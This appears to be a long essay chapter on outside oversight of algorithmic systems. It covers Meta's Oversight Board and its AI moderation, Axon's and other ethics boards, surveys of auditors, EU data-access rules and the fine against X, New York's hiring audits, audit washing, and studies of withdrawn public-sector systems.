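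In 2022, the Oversight Board urged Meta to recheck banked images whose removal users often appealed successfully. Its five-year report, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, records that Meta has since set up a team to manage the banks and introduced a mechanism that detects a "spike" in wrongly banked content. The obvious test of the mechanism would be to measure how long a wrongly banked image now stays in the bank after its first few successful appeals.

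The banks can also lack images they should contain. In 2024 the Board examined two sexual deepfakes, one resembling an American public figure and the other an Indian one. Meta had added the first to a bank but not the second. When the Board asked why, Meta said it had relied on media reports, and there had been none about the Indian image. A private person whose face someone puts on a naked body can't expect news coverage either, so relying on media reports affected far more people than the two in the case.

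The Board's access was also useful in a case from the war in Gaza. A moderation classifier gives each post a score for how likely it is to break a rule, and Meta removes posts that score above a threshold. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Meta temporarily lowered several thresholds for posts from Israel and Gaza. This caught more violations but also removed many posts that were allowed. Software removed a video about a strike at al-Shifa hospital and rejected the user's appeal, without human review at either stage. Outside testers might have noticed that more posts were disappearing, but they could not have seen that Meta had changed the thresholds.

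### An account ban and 750 comments

Until 2026 the Oversight Board ruled on posts but not on banned accounts. In June 2026 it published its first decision about a ban, in a case Meta had referred to it as a pilot. The account had more than 70,000 followers on Instagram, and two of its posts showed a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. In *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, the Board's members agreed that Meta had been right to ban the account permanently.

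They were less satisfied with how Meta had reached its decision. Meta reviewed the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she happened to know, and a victim without such contacts would have had nowhere to turn. Meta's published rules also contradicted each other, with one page giving a 30-day block on posting after five strikes and another after ten. On Instagram, the main penalty short of a ban was to stop an account from broadcasting live. Meta had imposed it on this account ten times, although the violations at issue were in ordinary posts.

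More than 750 people sent public comments, mostly about their own bans. Many wrote that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others had lost accounts that hackers had misused. Commenters often believed that software had made both the original decision and the decision on appeal. One commenter in the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* describes "repeated templated responses" from a supervisor, after which Meta blocked any further reply.

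These commenters chose to write in, so their number doesn't measure what share of bans are wrong, and some of them may have broken the rules. But so many similar reports from around the world are a good reason to check a random sample of bans. The Board can't do that by itself. It also can't take up the commenters' own cases, because its charter and bylaws give it no authority to hear appeals about disabled accounts.

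The Board made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot, according to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*. Instead, it set out principles, including that users should get detailed reasons for a ban, learn what part automation played, and be able to explain themselves in writing when they appeal. The digital rights group SMEX had submitted a comment asking for clearer rules on when a violation leads to a ban, and it found many of its proposals in the decision. Meta welcomed the ruling and promised an update after reviewing the Board's suggestions, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*.

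Meta's choice of case affected what the Board could find out. The account had threatened to shoot a journalist, so hardly anyone would defend it, and Meta's internal experts had made the decision. On 2 December 2026 the Board announced another account case referred by Meta, about an Instagram profile showing leaders of a Romanian fascist movement. A human reviewer had assessed that profile too, according to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). Neither case tests the commenters' main complaint, that software bans innocent people and then rejects their appeals.

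### What "implemented" means

Turner (2026) reports in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that Meta had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations by the end of 2025, though a response can be a refusal. The Board's five-year report says Meta had implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations.

That is a high figure for advice that Meta is free to ignore, but it should be interpreted carefully. The Board's online tracker distinguishes recommendations that Meta has published evidence of carrying out from those that Meta only says it has carried out or describes as something it already does. The percentage also counts every recommendation equally, although rewording a help page is much easier than retraining a classifier. A company could reach 75% by accepting the easy proposals and declining the difficult ones. Meta and the Board both have an interest in a high number, since each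 presents the arrangement as a success.

It is more informative to look at what happened after particular changes:

| Change | Reported result | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Users can explain the context of a post when they appeal | 80% of the 7 million people who appealed over hate speech removals in February 2024 did so | Whether Meta restored more wrongly removed posts |
| Meta allows "marg bar Khamenei" ("down with" or "death to" Iran's leader) as a protest slogan | 29% more Instagram posts with the phrase, across the same pages, groups and accounts | How much of the rise came from the protests themselves |
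| Meta relaxes its rule on the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr" | 19.5% more posts a day with the word among those with over 50,000 views | Whether more posts that praise violence also stayed up |
| First-time offenders can do a short exercise to avoid a strike | Nearly 3 million people started it in three months of 2025, and over 80% finished | Whether they broke fewer rules afterwards |

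These results show that Meta made changes that reached millions of people. Most of the results count how many people used a feature or how many posts appeared, which is easier than measuring mistakes. The Board's own data team calculated the figure for "shaheed", but Meta reported the figures on appeals.

A direct test would take fairly little effort. People who don't work for Meta could recheck 1,000 randomly chosen removals from before a change and 1,000 from after it. If about 10% were wrong, a sample of that size would give the error rate to within about two percentage points. Meta has enough removals to sample, since it received 7 million appeals in one month under one rule. It would have to hand over the posts, including some that users have since deleted, and the reviewers would need to agree on what the rules mean.

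### Meta hands more moderation to AI

In March 2026 Meta announced that AI would make more of the decisions about account bans and appeals. It later cut thousands of jobs, including some held by people who had made these decisions. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking for explanations of bans and for human review, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026). The article describes the case of Athenia Rodney, who runs a group that celebrates Juneteenth. Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. She sent identity documents, complained to a regulator and wrote to Meta's employees, without success until the *New York Times* intervened.

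Meta's spokesman Daniel Roberts replied that the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He added that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper had raised. His figures compare the new tools with people, so they don't show whether the new tools are better than the older software that the wrongly banned users were complaining about.

It is also unclear what the 13% refers to. Suppose human reviewers ban 100,000 accounts and get 5,000 of them wrong. If AI lowers the error rate by 13%, from 5% to 4.35%, but bans 15% more accounts, it will still wrongly ban about 5,000 accounts. A single figure for mistakes may also combine wrongful bans with missed violations, and may count a deleted comment the same as a lost business. Meta may well be right that AI does better on average. The Board could help settle the matter if Meta gave it the test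 data and a sample of the decisions.

The Board's co-chairs raised the lack of such evidence on 20 October 2026, after Meta made two mistakes close to elections. It had removed accounts belonging to No Kings, an American protest movement, and restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was standing for re-election. *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that Meta blamed technical glitches. The co-chairs believed that Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the first error and that its staff should have passed the second to a team of experts. They did not attribute either mistake to the new AI tools.

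The statement by the Oversight Board (2026) also shows how long a recommendation can go unfulfilled. After Meta's failures in Brazil's 2022 election, the Board called on the company to develop and share measures of how well its election work succeeds. Four years after the election, the co-chairs found that Meta still published counts of its activity, such as the number of accounts removed, but no measure of effectiveness. The Board had identified the problem correctly but could do little except repeat its recommendation. Its statement wasn't a ruling, so it didn't oblige Meta to act.

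### Axon's ethics board

Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. Unlike Meta's Board, it mostly considered products before launch and received no appeals from the people they affected. In 2019 it advised against putting face recognition on body cameras because the technology wasn't reliable enough, and Axon agreed not to sell cameras with the feature for the time being. This may have prevented wrongful stops, though nobody can measure how many because the product never went on sale.

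In 2022 the members of Axon's oversight board voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced that the company would develop such drones for schools. Nine members resigned in June. Axon paused the project at about the same time, but it was also facing heavy public criticism, so the resignations were probably only part of the reason.

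Axon later formed another advisory council. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition, which the first board had advised against. Barry Friedman, the first board's former chair, worried that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate or outside scrutiny. The technology had become more accurate since 2019, so it was not unreasonable to revisit the decision. But the first board could only advise, and Axon was free to stop following its advice.

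### The West Midlands data ethics committee

The police force for Birmingham and the surrounding area has a data ethics committee, which the force and its elected commissioner set up in 2019. Its members include lawyers, data specialists and people with experience of community work. The committee advises on the force's data projects, mostly while they are still proposals or prototypes, and publishes its minutes.

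The committee's best-known case concerned a model meant to predict who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife. The developers had reported accuracy of up to 75%, but in 2020 they themselves discovered a coding error, and the corrected figure was below 20%. The committee unanimously declined to support the model in that form, and the police never used it. The committee's contribution was to insist that the error mattered and to leave a public record, without which outsiders might never have heard of it.

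The committee's advice doesn't bind the chief constable. One of the two officials the committee advises is the police and crime commissioner, and the British government has announced plans to abolish these commissioners in 2028, so the committee's position may also change.

### DeepMind Health's panel and Google's council

DeepMind, a British AI company owned by Google, appointed a panel of unpaid outsiders in 2016 to scrutinise its work with hospitals. The panel published annual reports and had a budget to commission its own checks. It reviewed Streams, an app in use at London's Royal Free hospital that alerted doctors to possible kidney injury. However, Streams relied on a fixed formula from the National Health Service rather than a learned model.

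Security testers hired by the panel found only minor weaknesses in the app. Journalists exposed the most serious problem in 2016, when they revealed how much patient data the hospital was sharing with DeepMind. In July 2017 the data protection regulator ruled that the hospital had broken the law by handing over about 1.6 million patients' records. The panel published its first report two days later. Its second, in 2018, raised concerns about DeepMind's business model and its relationship with Google. That November Google announced that it would absorb DeepMind's health team, and the panel ended. Its members had done what the company asked, but they had no say in whether the panel would survive a reorganisation.

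In March 2019, Google named eight outside members to a council on advanced technology and planned four meetings for that year. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council just over a week after announcing it, before it had met or reviewed any system.

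One reason such bodies differ in quality may be their members' expertise. *A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations* says that members should know both the field and machine learning, and warns that well-meaning members without that knowledge may approve flawed algorithms. The Counter Extremism Project made a similar complaint about Meta's Board and wanted computer scientists added to it. Expertise probably helps, but it didn't decide these four cases. Axon's board understood the drones well enough to reject them, but its objection failed because the chief executive could overrule it.

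### Do boards give cover?

Critics say a board lets a company look accountable while still making all the important decisions itself. Ben Green made much the same objection to case reviewers, whose presence can make an unjust system look legitimate.

Meta's case offers some evidence for this. The Board can overturn decisions about single posts but is "largely sidelined" from Mark Zuckerberg's major policy changes, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Meta's Oversight Board Takes Up Permanent Bans In Landmark Case*. In January 2025, for instance, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the Board later criticised it for acting hastily. Meta also makes use of favourable rulings. The Board's account-ban decision was full of complaints about Meta's procedures, but Meta pointed out in its response that the Board had upheld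 the ban. Turner, writing for Meta, calls the Board "an industry-leading model of independent oversight".

The Board's members acknowledge in their five-year report that they never get as much access or influence as they would like, and that no other platform has followed Meta's example. They also don't act much like people hired to shield Meta from criticism. In September 2026 they ruled that Facebook must take down deepfakes of a Muslim campaigner and a Scottish councillor, and made nine recommendations (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*).

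The Board's harsh words don't disprove the charge, since a company can benefit from a critic it is free to ignore. The changes to Meta's systems are better evidence, because a board that existed only for show would not have produced them. Facebook didn't know about the breast cancer error until the Board took the case, and Meta had left the cartoon in its bank through 215 appeals. Meta changed an automated system after each case, and the effect of the first change was measured.

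The Board could still do harm on balance if it persuaded lawmakers that they needn't act. That is hard to test, but the Board was already issuing rulings in 2022 and didn't stop the European Union from adopting the Digital Services Act that year. The United States has passed no comparable law, though Congress has had many other reasons not to.

The charge applies to the other bodies to different degrees. Google's council was too short-lived to bring the company anything but bad publicity. Axon's board gave the company credibility for four years, and members who resigned publicly took some of it away. But members can resign only once, and the company is then free to choose new advisers.

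Meta's Board seems to give the company some cover, but it has also corrected faults that Meta had missed or neglected. It has been most useful where users could bring their own cases. The breast cancer post and the cartoon both reached it through users' appeals, which exposed faults that Meta hadn't looked for. Meta itself has supplied both cases about banned accounts so far, and they concerned human decisions that it could readily defend. The bylaws provide for user appeals about profiles, groups and pages "in the future", but set no date.

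## What surveys and official decisions show about working conditions

Meta has to respond to its Oversight Board's recommendations, even if it rejects them. Most outside supervisors have no right to a reply, and many can't get the data they need. Auditors have complained about this in surveys for years. Stronger evidence has come from the EU since December 2025, because EU officials have read one platform's internal documents and ruled on how it treated researchers.

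### What auditors reported in 2022

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, listed 438 people at 189 organisations who audited algorithms or did closely related work. They interviewed ten leading figures and sent a survey to contacts at every organisation on the list. The Algorithmic Justice League publishes the study on its website. Of the 152 people who replied, 56 had taken part in an audit. The auditors among them reported these problems:

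| Problem | Share of auditors |
|---|---|
| Had recommended changes that the operator didn't make | 80% |
| Had no commitment from the operator to fix problems by a set date | 65% |
| Couldn't require changes before launch | 53% |
| Lacked access to reports of harm after launch | 42% |
| Lacked access to the system's outputs or decisions | 40% |

The 80% figure means that most auditors have had at least one recommendation refused. It doesn't measure how often operators refuse, because an auditor who made 20 recommendations and saw the operator adopt 19 would still be counted.

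None of the in-house auditors lacked data or technical access, but 58% of contractors and 50% of independent auditors did. In-house auditors and contractors had more trouble publishing than independent auditors. When the survey asked 43 auditors for a link to their work, only four linked to results. Cathy O'Neil, who runs an auditing firm, said she couldn't demand publication because clients "simply won't hire me".

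Several interviewees said that company lawyers discourage audits because a company that has never looked for discrimination can more easily deny knowing about it. This supports the suspicion that some operators miss harm because they do not want to find it.

The sample was small and probably close to the researchers' own circle. Respondents named Buolamwini and Raji, two of the researchers, among the best auditors in the field. Only 43 auditors answered the questions about unmet needs, so even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on the 65% figure. Each employment group had no more than 16 people. Of all the respondents, 124 came from the US, the UK or the EU, while Africa, Asia and South America had one auditor each.

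Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommend that lawmakers require independent audits against clear standards and require the main findings to be published. They also want operators to tell people when an algorithm makes decisions about them, harm to be reported in standard ways, and the people most at risk to take part in audits. Finally, they propose formally evaluating auditors and perhaps accrediting them. Almost all respondents (95%) supported compulsory audits, though some of them would gain work from such a law. Accreditation was much less popular, and 75 respondents ranked it last among their priorities for regulation. One worry is that it could shut out journalists and community groups.

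### Later studies of tools and access

*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) catalogued 390 auditing tools and drew on 27 interviews with 35 people who build or use them. Many of the tools help evaluate a model, but few help discover harm or make an operator respond to it. The researchers found interviewees through their own contacts, and 22 of the interviews were with people in North America.

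By 2026 some social media data had become harder to get. *Ctrl-F-Resist* (2026) interviewed civil society groups that monitor the far right online. They could still collect data from Telegram fairly easily, but one participant called Instagram and Facebook "way more difficult". Others said data they used to get from Meta and X had disappeared or become too expensive. Some groups' computers crashed when they tried to process large collections, so a right to data would solve only part of their problem.

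*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed audits of systems that combine components from several companies. Nearly 75% of these audits were conducted internally, perhaps because outsiders couldn't see all the parts.

*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) gives a more encouraging account from the Global South, where the 2022 survey had almost no respondents. It reports that small teams of auditors on modest budgets found material problems in every system they examined, and that the operators had not identified these problems. The paper describes its authors' own work, and they had several hundred earlier audits to learn from, so a new group might need more time and money. Finding problems in every system may mean that the systems were all poor, or that the auditors counted faults that nearly any system would have.

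### Two routes to platform data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is meant to give researchers access that doesn't depend on a platform's goodwill. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU. Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale (2026), in *Seeing in the dark*, describe its two routes:

| | Public data | Internal data |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Whatever the platform shows publicly, such as posts | Data that only the platform holds |
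| Who qualifies | Researchers, including those at non-profits, who are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can protect the data | Researchers who meet these conditions and also belong to a recognised research organisation |
| Who decides | The platform | A national regulator |
| Available since | 2023 | 29 October 2025 |

A researcher who wants internal data applies to the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, which for many of the largest platforms is Ireland. She must show that her project needs the data and that the request is proportionate. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must then propose an alternative. The regulator has 15 days to rule on the objection.

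Researchers can use either route only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as illegal content or threats to elections, fundamental rights, health and children. This range of risks is broad, but Article 40 doesn't cover smaller platforms, hospital software or a council's benefit model.

The necessity test may also cause trouble, because researchers must justify a request before they know what data the platform holds. Botero Arcila and colleagues argue that regulators should allow access to data about how the whole platform behaves. Someone who searches for posts containing "vaccine", for example, gets those posts but doesn't learn what share they were of all the posts people saw. The argument is sensible, but regulators and courts haven't yet settled how broadly to read the Article.

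Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, draw on an 18-month pilot of the internal route. They expected the first decisions in late February 2026 and thought early requests would be slow. They also describe a circular problem in which researchers need data to win a grant and a grant to pay for the time spent getting data.

### The decision against X

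In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a platform had broken the Digital Services Act. A third of the fine, €40 million, was for restricting researchers' access to public data. The rest concerned X's paid blue ticks and its database of advertisements.

*What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the Commission's findings. Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch and Seiling for a project that helps researchers obtain data, so both have a stake in the dispute. But readers can check their account against the partly redacted copy of the decision that Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published in January 2026.

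For five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it approved 4.7%. Three employees worked on applications part-time. They gave applicants two weeks to answer questions but sometimes took more than a month to reply. The access X granted was equivalent to a service anyone could buy for $5,000 a month.

X's reasons for rejecting researchers are better evidence of obstruction than a low approval rate, since unqualified people may have applied. X turned away researchers based outside the EU, though the Digital Services Act sets no such condition for public data. It also required projects to deal directly and exclusively with risks in the EU, which would exclude a study comparing election interference in France and Brazil. The Commission rejected both grounds and said that platforms can't refuse public data just because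 a researcher isn't affiliated with an institution. It found no breach in how long X gave researchers access.

The Commission also ruled that X may not use its terms of service to forbid eligible researchers from scraping public data. Researchers do not have to ask X for permission first, though X may block them until they prove they are eligible. Such a ruling would have helped AlgorithmWatch in 2021, when it closed its Instagram project after Facebook objected to automated collection, but it would not have resolved Facebook's separate complaint about data protection.

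X then proposed to make access free, speed up its screening and drop the contractual ban on scraping for eligible researchers. According to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), the board of national regulators judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its weak auditing arrangements. The Commission accepted the plan anyway on 16 July 2026, after clarifying several points, and gave X six months to carry it out. An outside audit will follow. X has also challenged the fine in the EU's General Court. Researchers gained the right to public data in 2023, so if X meets its January 2027 deadline, the correction will have taken more than three years.

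In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines under the Digital Services Act, and Reddit and Roblox to its list of platforms (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Newly listed services have four months to comply, so researchers should be able to use Article 40 for ChatGPT from around the end of 2026.

### Viral posts and a withheld report

In October 2025, AlgorithmWatch sent a "mass request" for lists of the most viral posts to platforms including Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn. According to heise online's *3 years of DSA* (2025), the groups behind the request wanted to see quickly which disinformation was spreading most, and promised to challenge refusals in court. They also complained that Meta and TikTok had often supplied poor data.

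The request was well chosen because keyword searches can't produce such a list, and a platform would find it hard to refuse on privacy grounds when the posts are public and millions of people have seen them. What a court would do about a refusal is less clear. Peers notes that EU case law hasn't yet settled whether private parties can sue a large platform for breaching the Act.

Regulators sometimes withhold information that outside supervisors request. In September 2023 a journalist asked the Commission for X's first risk assessment, a report in which a platform must describe the harm its service may cause. The Commission refused without assessing which parts were sensitive. It argued that it could generally presume disclosure would harm X's commercial interests and the Commission's own investigation. X published a redacted version 14 months later, on the last day the law allowed, and the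 journalist said key parts were missing.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, recommended that the Commission examine the report and release as much as possible. The Commission declined, and described the wish to scrutinise a platform's compliance as a private interest. In May 2026 the Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) confirmed a finding of maladministration, but the Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to release anything. The Commission was right that some details could be confidential, but that justified removing only those details, and the law required X to publish the report in any case.

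### What the AI Act gives outsiders

The EU's AI Act covers many systems that Article 40 leaves out, including software that ranks job applicants or assesses benefit claims, and classes many of them as "high-risk". Amendments in 2026 postponed the main duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the main duties now begin on 2 August 2028.

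Some of the rights below have formally applied since August 2026, but they depend on the postponed rules about which systems are high-risk and what documents companies must keep. The table therefore gives the dates when the rights are likely to be useful.

| Provision | Who can use it | Useful from |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to a national market surveillance authority about a suspected breach | Anyone | August 2026 for banned practices, December 2027 for most high-risk systems |
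| Explanation of a significant decision based on a high-risk system's output | The person affected | December 2027 |
| Access to a system's documents and, if these aren't enough, a request for a technical test | Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies | December 2027 |
| Monitoring after sale, with reports of serious incidents | The supplier collects the data and reports to the authorities | December 2027 |

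The right to an explanation could have helped the parents in the Dutch childcare scandal because it covers decisions that officials make with a system's help, which the data protection right that Amnesty International described does not. To use it, parents would still have had to know or suspect that a system was involved.

The other provisions give outsiders less power than they may appear to. An authority must take complaints into account, but the Act sets no deadline for acting on them. Suppliers must monitor their systems after sale, but a charity has no right to see the results. Equality bodies can demand documents, which is an advance only if they have the staff to read them. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make the high-risk systems they already use comply with the Act.

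The Act has no equivalent of Article 40, so if the invented city were in the EU, a researcher could request data about Instagram's feed but not about the model that flags delivery riders. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues that audits by researchers and civil society are vital and should be part of the Act's system, but the amendments haven't added them.

### New York's hiring audits

Another approach is to make operators buy an audit. Since July 2023, New York City has required this of employers that use software to substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion. The audit must be less than a year old, and the employer must publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor can't have helped develop or use the software, but the employer or the software vendor pays for the audit.

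For each sex and ethnic group, and for combinations of the two, the auditor calculates:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If the software selects 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, the women's ratio is 0.15 ÷ 0.20 = 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The ratio also doesn't show whether the software chooses suitable people.

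Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had students search the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software plays a large enough part in their decisions to be covered. They have a reason to decide that it doesn't, since a low ratio in a published audit is useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue.

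New York City relied mainly on complaints to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reported that the responsible city department had received two complaints in two years. Its staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. They also made test calls to the city's helpline, and three-quarters of the calls did not reach the right department.

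If real callers fared equally badly, the two complaints might represent about eight attempts, which is still very few for a city with millions of workers. Applicants who receive a rejection email usually can't tell whether software or a recruiter rejected them, so complaints were a poor way to enforce this law.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to hire an independent auditor every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines four reports from the first round of audits, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and its rival KPMG audited TikTok.

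The auditors used methods from financial auditing, such as reading documents, interviewing managers and watching staff carry out a procedure. These methods can show that a control exists and works on the day of the visit, but they are less suited to a recommendation system that changes constantly. A platform's own description of its system may also be wrong. Earlier research found that TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as its reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

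The auditors also interpreted the same rule differently. Platforms may not show profiled advertisements to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. EY wrote that YouTube distinguished minors from adults with reasonable accuracy, but did not give an error rate or explain how it had checked. For Meta's platforms, EY took reasonable certainty to mean the age that users state, so a 14-year-old who claims to be 20 counts as an adult.

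KPMG was more candid about another rule, which requires platforms to let users change how their recommendations work. It said it couldn't get enough evidence that TikTok's controls had worked throughout the year. TikTok received a worse verdict than its competitors, whose auditors reported no such difficulty. If this happens generally, platforms have a reason to prefer auditors who are less open about gaps in their evidence.

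Four reports by two firms are too few to establish a general pattern. Solarova and colleagues also read only the public versions, and the confidential annexes may contain the missing tests. The team recommends tests with simulated users, a method that some of its members use. Such tests would have helped here, because an auditor can change a setting on an automated account and measure the effect on its feed.

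Auditors can also criticise the companies that pay them. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub again refused to check all users' ages, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites, but its auditor rejected the argument. The audit found the problem but did not get it corrected. Unlike an employer in New York, Pornhub has a regulator that receives the audit and can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

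Outside groups can bring evidence to the same regulator. In 2025 nine organisations complained about advertising on X after an investigation by the non-profit AI Forensics. Stieffatre reports in *Nine civil society organisations urge European Commission to open a new investigation* that a McDonald's campaign excluded users who had used keywords linked to antidepressants, suicide or the company's trade union. The Act forbids platforms to show advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as data about people's health or political opinions. When KPMG audited TikTok, it tested whether the platform blocked forbidden keywords, but such a test can miss ordinary words that reveal the same sensitive information.

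### Audit washing

Audit washing means using an audit to make a system look safe or fair when the audit doesn't support that claim. The audit itself may have been done honestly. Suppose the council hires a firm to check whether its benefit model treats men and women equally, and the model passes. If the council then announces that independent auditors have found the model fair, it misleads the delivery riders, because nobody checked how the model treats them.

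Costanza-Chock and colleagues describe two disputed cases in hiring software. HireVue commissioned an audit from O'Neil's firm, and critics said the company misrepresented the results and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement to read the report. Pymetrics promoted a study as a "third-party audit" although it had paid for the work and several of its employees were co-authors. The pymetrics case is less serious because the researchers published their methods and results, so readers could judge the study.

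*Outsider Oversight* (2022) points to other industries where auditors compromised their work because the companies they audited chose or paid them. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) predicts that traditional auditing firms, standards bodies and investors will shape the market for AI audits. An audit paid for by the operator can still be sound, as FTI's verdict on Pornhub shows. Whether an audit defines a failing result is more revealing than who paid for it. New York's law doesn't define one, so any employer that publishes its ratios, whatever they are, can truthfully say it has undergone an independent bias audit.

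### Lawsuits, money and governments

Independent groups are not paid by the operator, but they are easier to intimidate. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had reported a rise in hate speech on the platform. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. Even if a small organisation wins such a case, it can lose months of work and a large part of its budget. In meetings with Pierri and colleagues, some other platforms also alluded to possible legal action against researchers.

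Researchers who cooperate with a platform may lose control of the evidence. Pierri and colleagues describe a large study of the 2020 US election by Meta and about two dozen academics. Meta had temporarily changed its algorithms because of the election, and the study didn't disclose this. A later independent analysis found that, as a result, the study made Meta's platforms look better at limiting misinformation than they normally were.

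Grants create a different kind of dependence. AlgorithmWatch gets nearly all its income from grants, and a funder can withdraw without giving a reason. The US government has cut funding for research on misinformation and related subjects. Pierri and colleagues write that political pressure and legal costs have led whole research labs to close.

Governments have also acted against individuals. In December 2025 the US State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor speech. They included Imran Ahmed, who heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, and the two leaders of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse. A judge temporarily barred the government from detaining Ahmed, who lives in the United States. Researchers with an American visa or grant now have a personal reason to avoid studying how platforms moderate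 speech.

### The critics' case

Critics say that some of these groups overstate their findings and that others are political campaigns presented as research. Some evidence supports both charges.

In 2021 the Center for Countering Digital Hate attributed 65% of the anti-vaccine content in a sample from Facebook and Twitter to twelve people. Facebook replied that the twelve accounted for about 0.05% of views of vaccine-related content on its platform. Both figures could be correct, because the Center counted anti-vaccine posts and shares in a sample it had chosen, while Facebook counted views of everything about vaccines, including official advice. Many people took the 65% to describe the platforms as a whole, which the sample couldn't establish, and outsiders couldn't check Facebook's number.

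The charge of political aims also has some basis. In 2024, journalists published planning documents in which the Center listed "Kill Musk's Twitter" as a priority. The court that dismissed X's lawsuit didn't decide whether the group's research was accurate. AlgorithmWatch openly combines research with campaigning, and Marsh's job includes connecting the two. Such groups need publicity and grants, and alarming results bring more of both.

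House Republicans call the Digital Services Act a censorship law. This is a weak objection to Article 40, because a right to copy public posts doesn't remove any of them. It is a stronger objection to the Act's duty to reduce systemic risks, because research on lawful but misleading posts could encourage a platform to suppress them.

None of this shows that a particular finding is false. Operators have at least as strong an interest in the result, and hold the data. One journalist interviewed for *Who Audits the Auditors?* sends all the data and code to the company under investigation before publication, because the company has the best reason to look for mistakes. Other groups could do the same. But a platform that forbids scraping also stops neutral researchers from repeating a study, even one it believes is wrong.

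## Collections of systems that were withdrawn

An operator can dispute a finding for years and keep its system running. Two research teams have compared dozens of cases to learn what makes operators withdraw their systems. Both found that press coverage, campaigns and lawsuits often come before a withdrawal, but because of how they chose their cases, neither can say how often such pressure works.

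### Sixty-one cancelled systems

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, looked for automated systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled. Their research group, the Data Justice Lab, asked researchers and campaigners for examples and searched news reports, government documents and websites by keyword. By September 2020 they had found 61 cases in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Of these, 32 concerned policing and justice, and 12 concerned welfare and benefit fraud.

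Thirty-one of the 61 systems had gone into use. Agencies dropped nine others after a pilot, as Amsterdam later did with its welfare model, and three during development. The remaining 18 cases were bans or moratoriums that authorities imposed in advance, many of them on face recognition. Some police forces may have tried the software before the ban, but in general campaigners in these 18 cases prevented a use rather than found harm in a deployed system.

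The team recorded what had influenced each decision. These were the six most common factors:

| Factor | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agency or politicians doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Campaigners or community groups criticised it or protested | 26 |
| Journalists reported critically on it | 24 |
| Legal action, including bans by city councils | 19 |
| Officials worried about privacy, fairness or discrimination | 13 |
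| Critical review by a government body | 12 |

One case can count in several rows. Across all ten factors there are 147 entries, or about 2.4 per case.

Doubts about effectiveness rank first among the reasons for withdrawal, so agencies may often drop a system because it doesn't work well, whether or not anyone has shown that it is unfair. Outsiders can raise these doubts. The German state of Baden-Württemberg tested burglary-prediction software for four years, then dropped it after an evaluation by a Max Planck institute found disappointing results.

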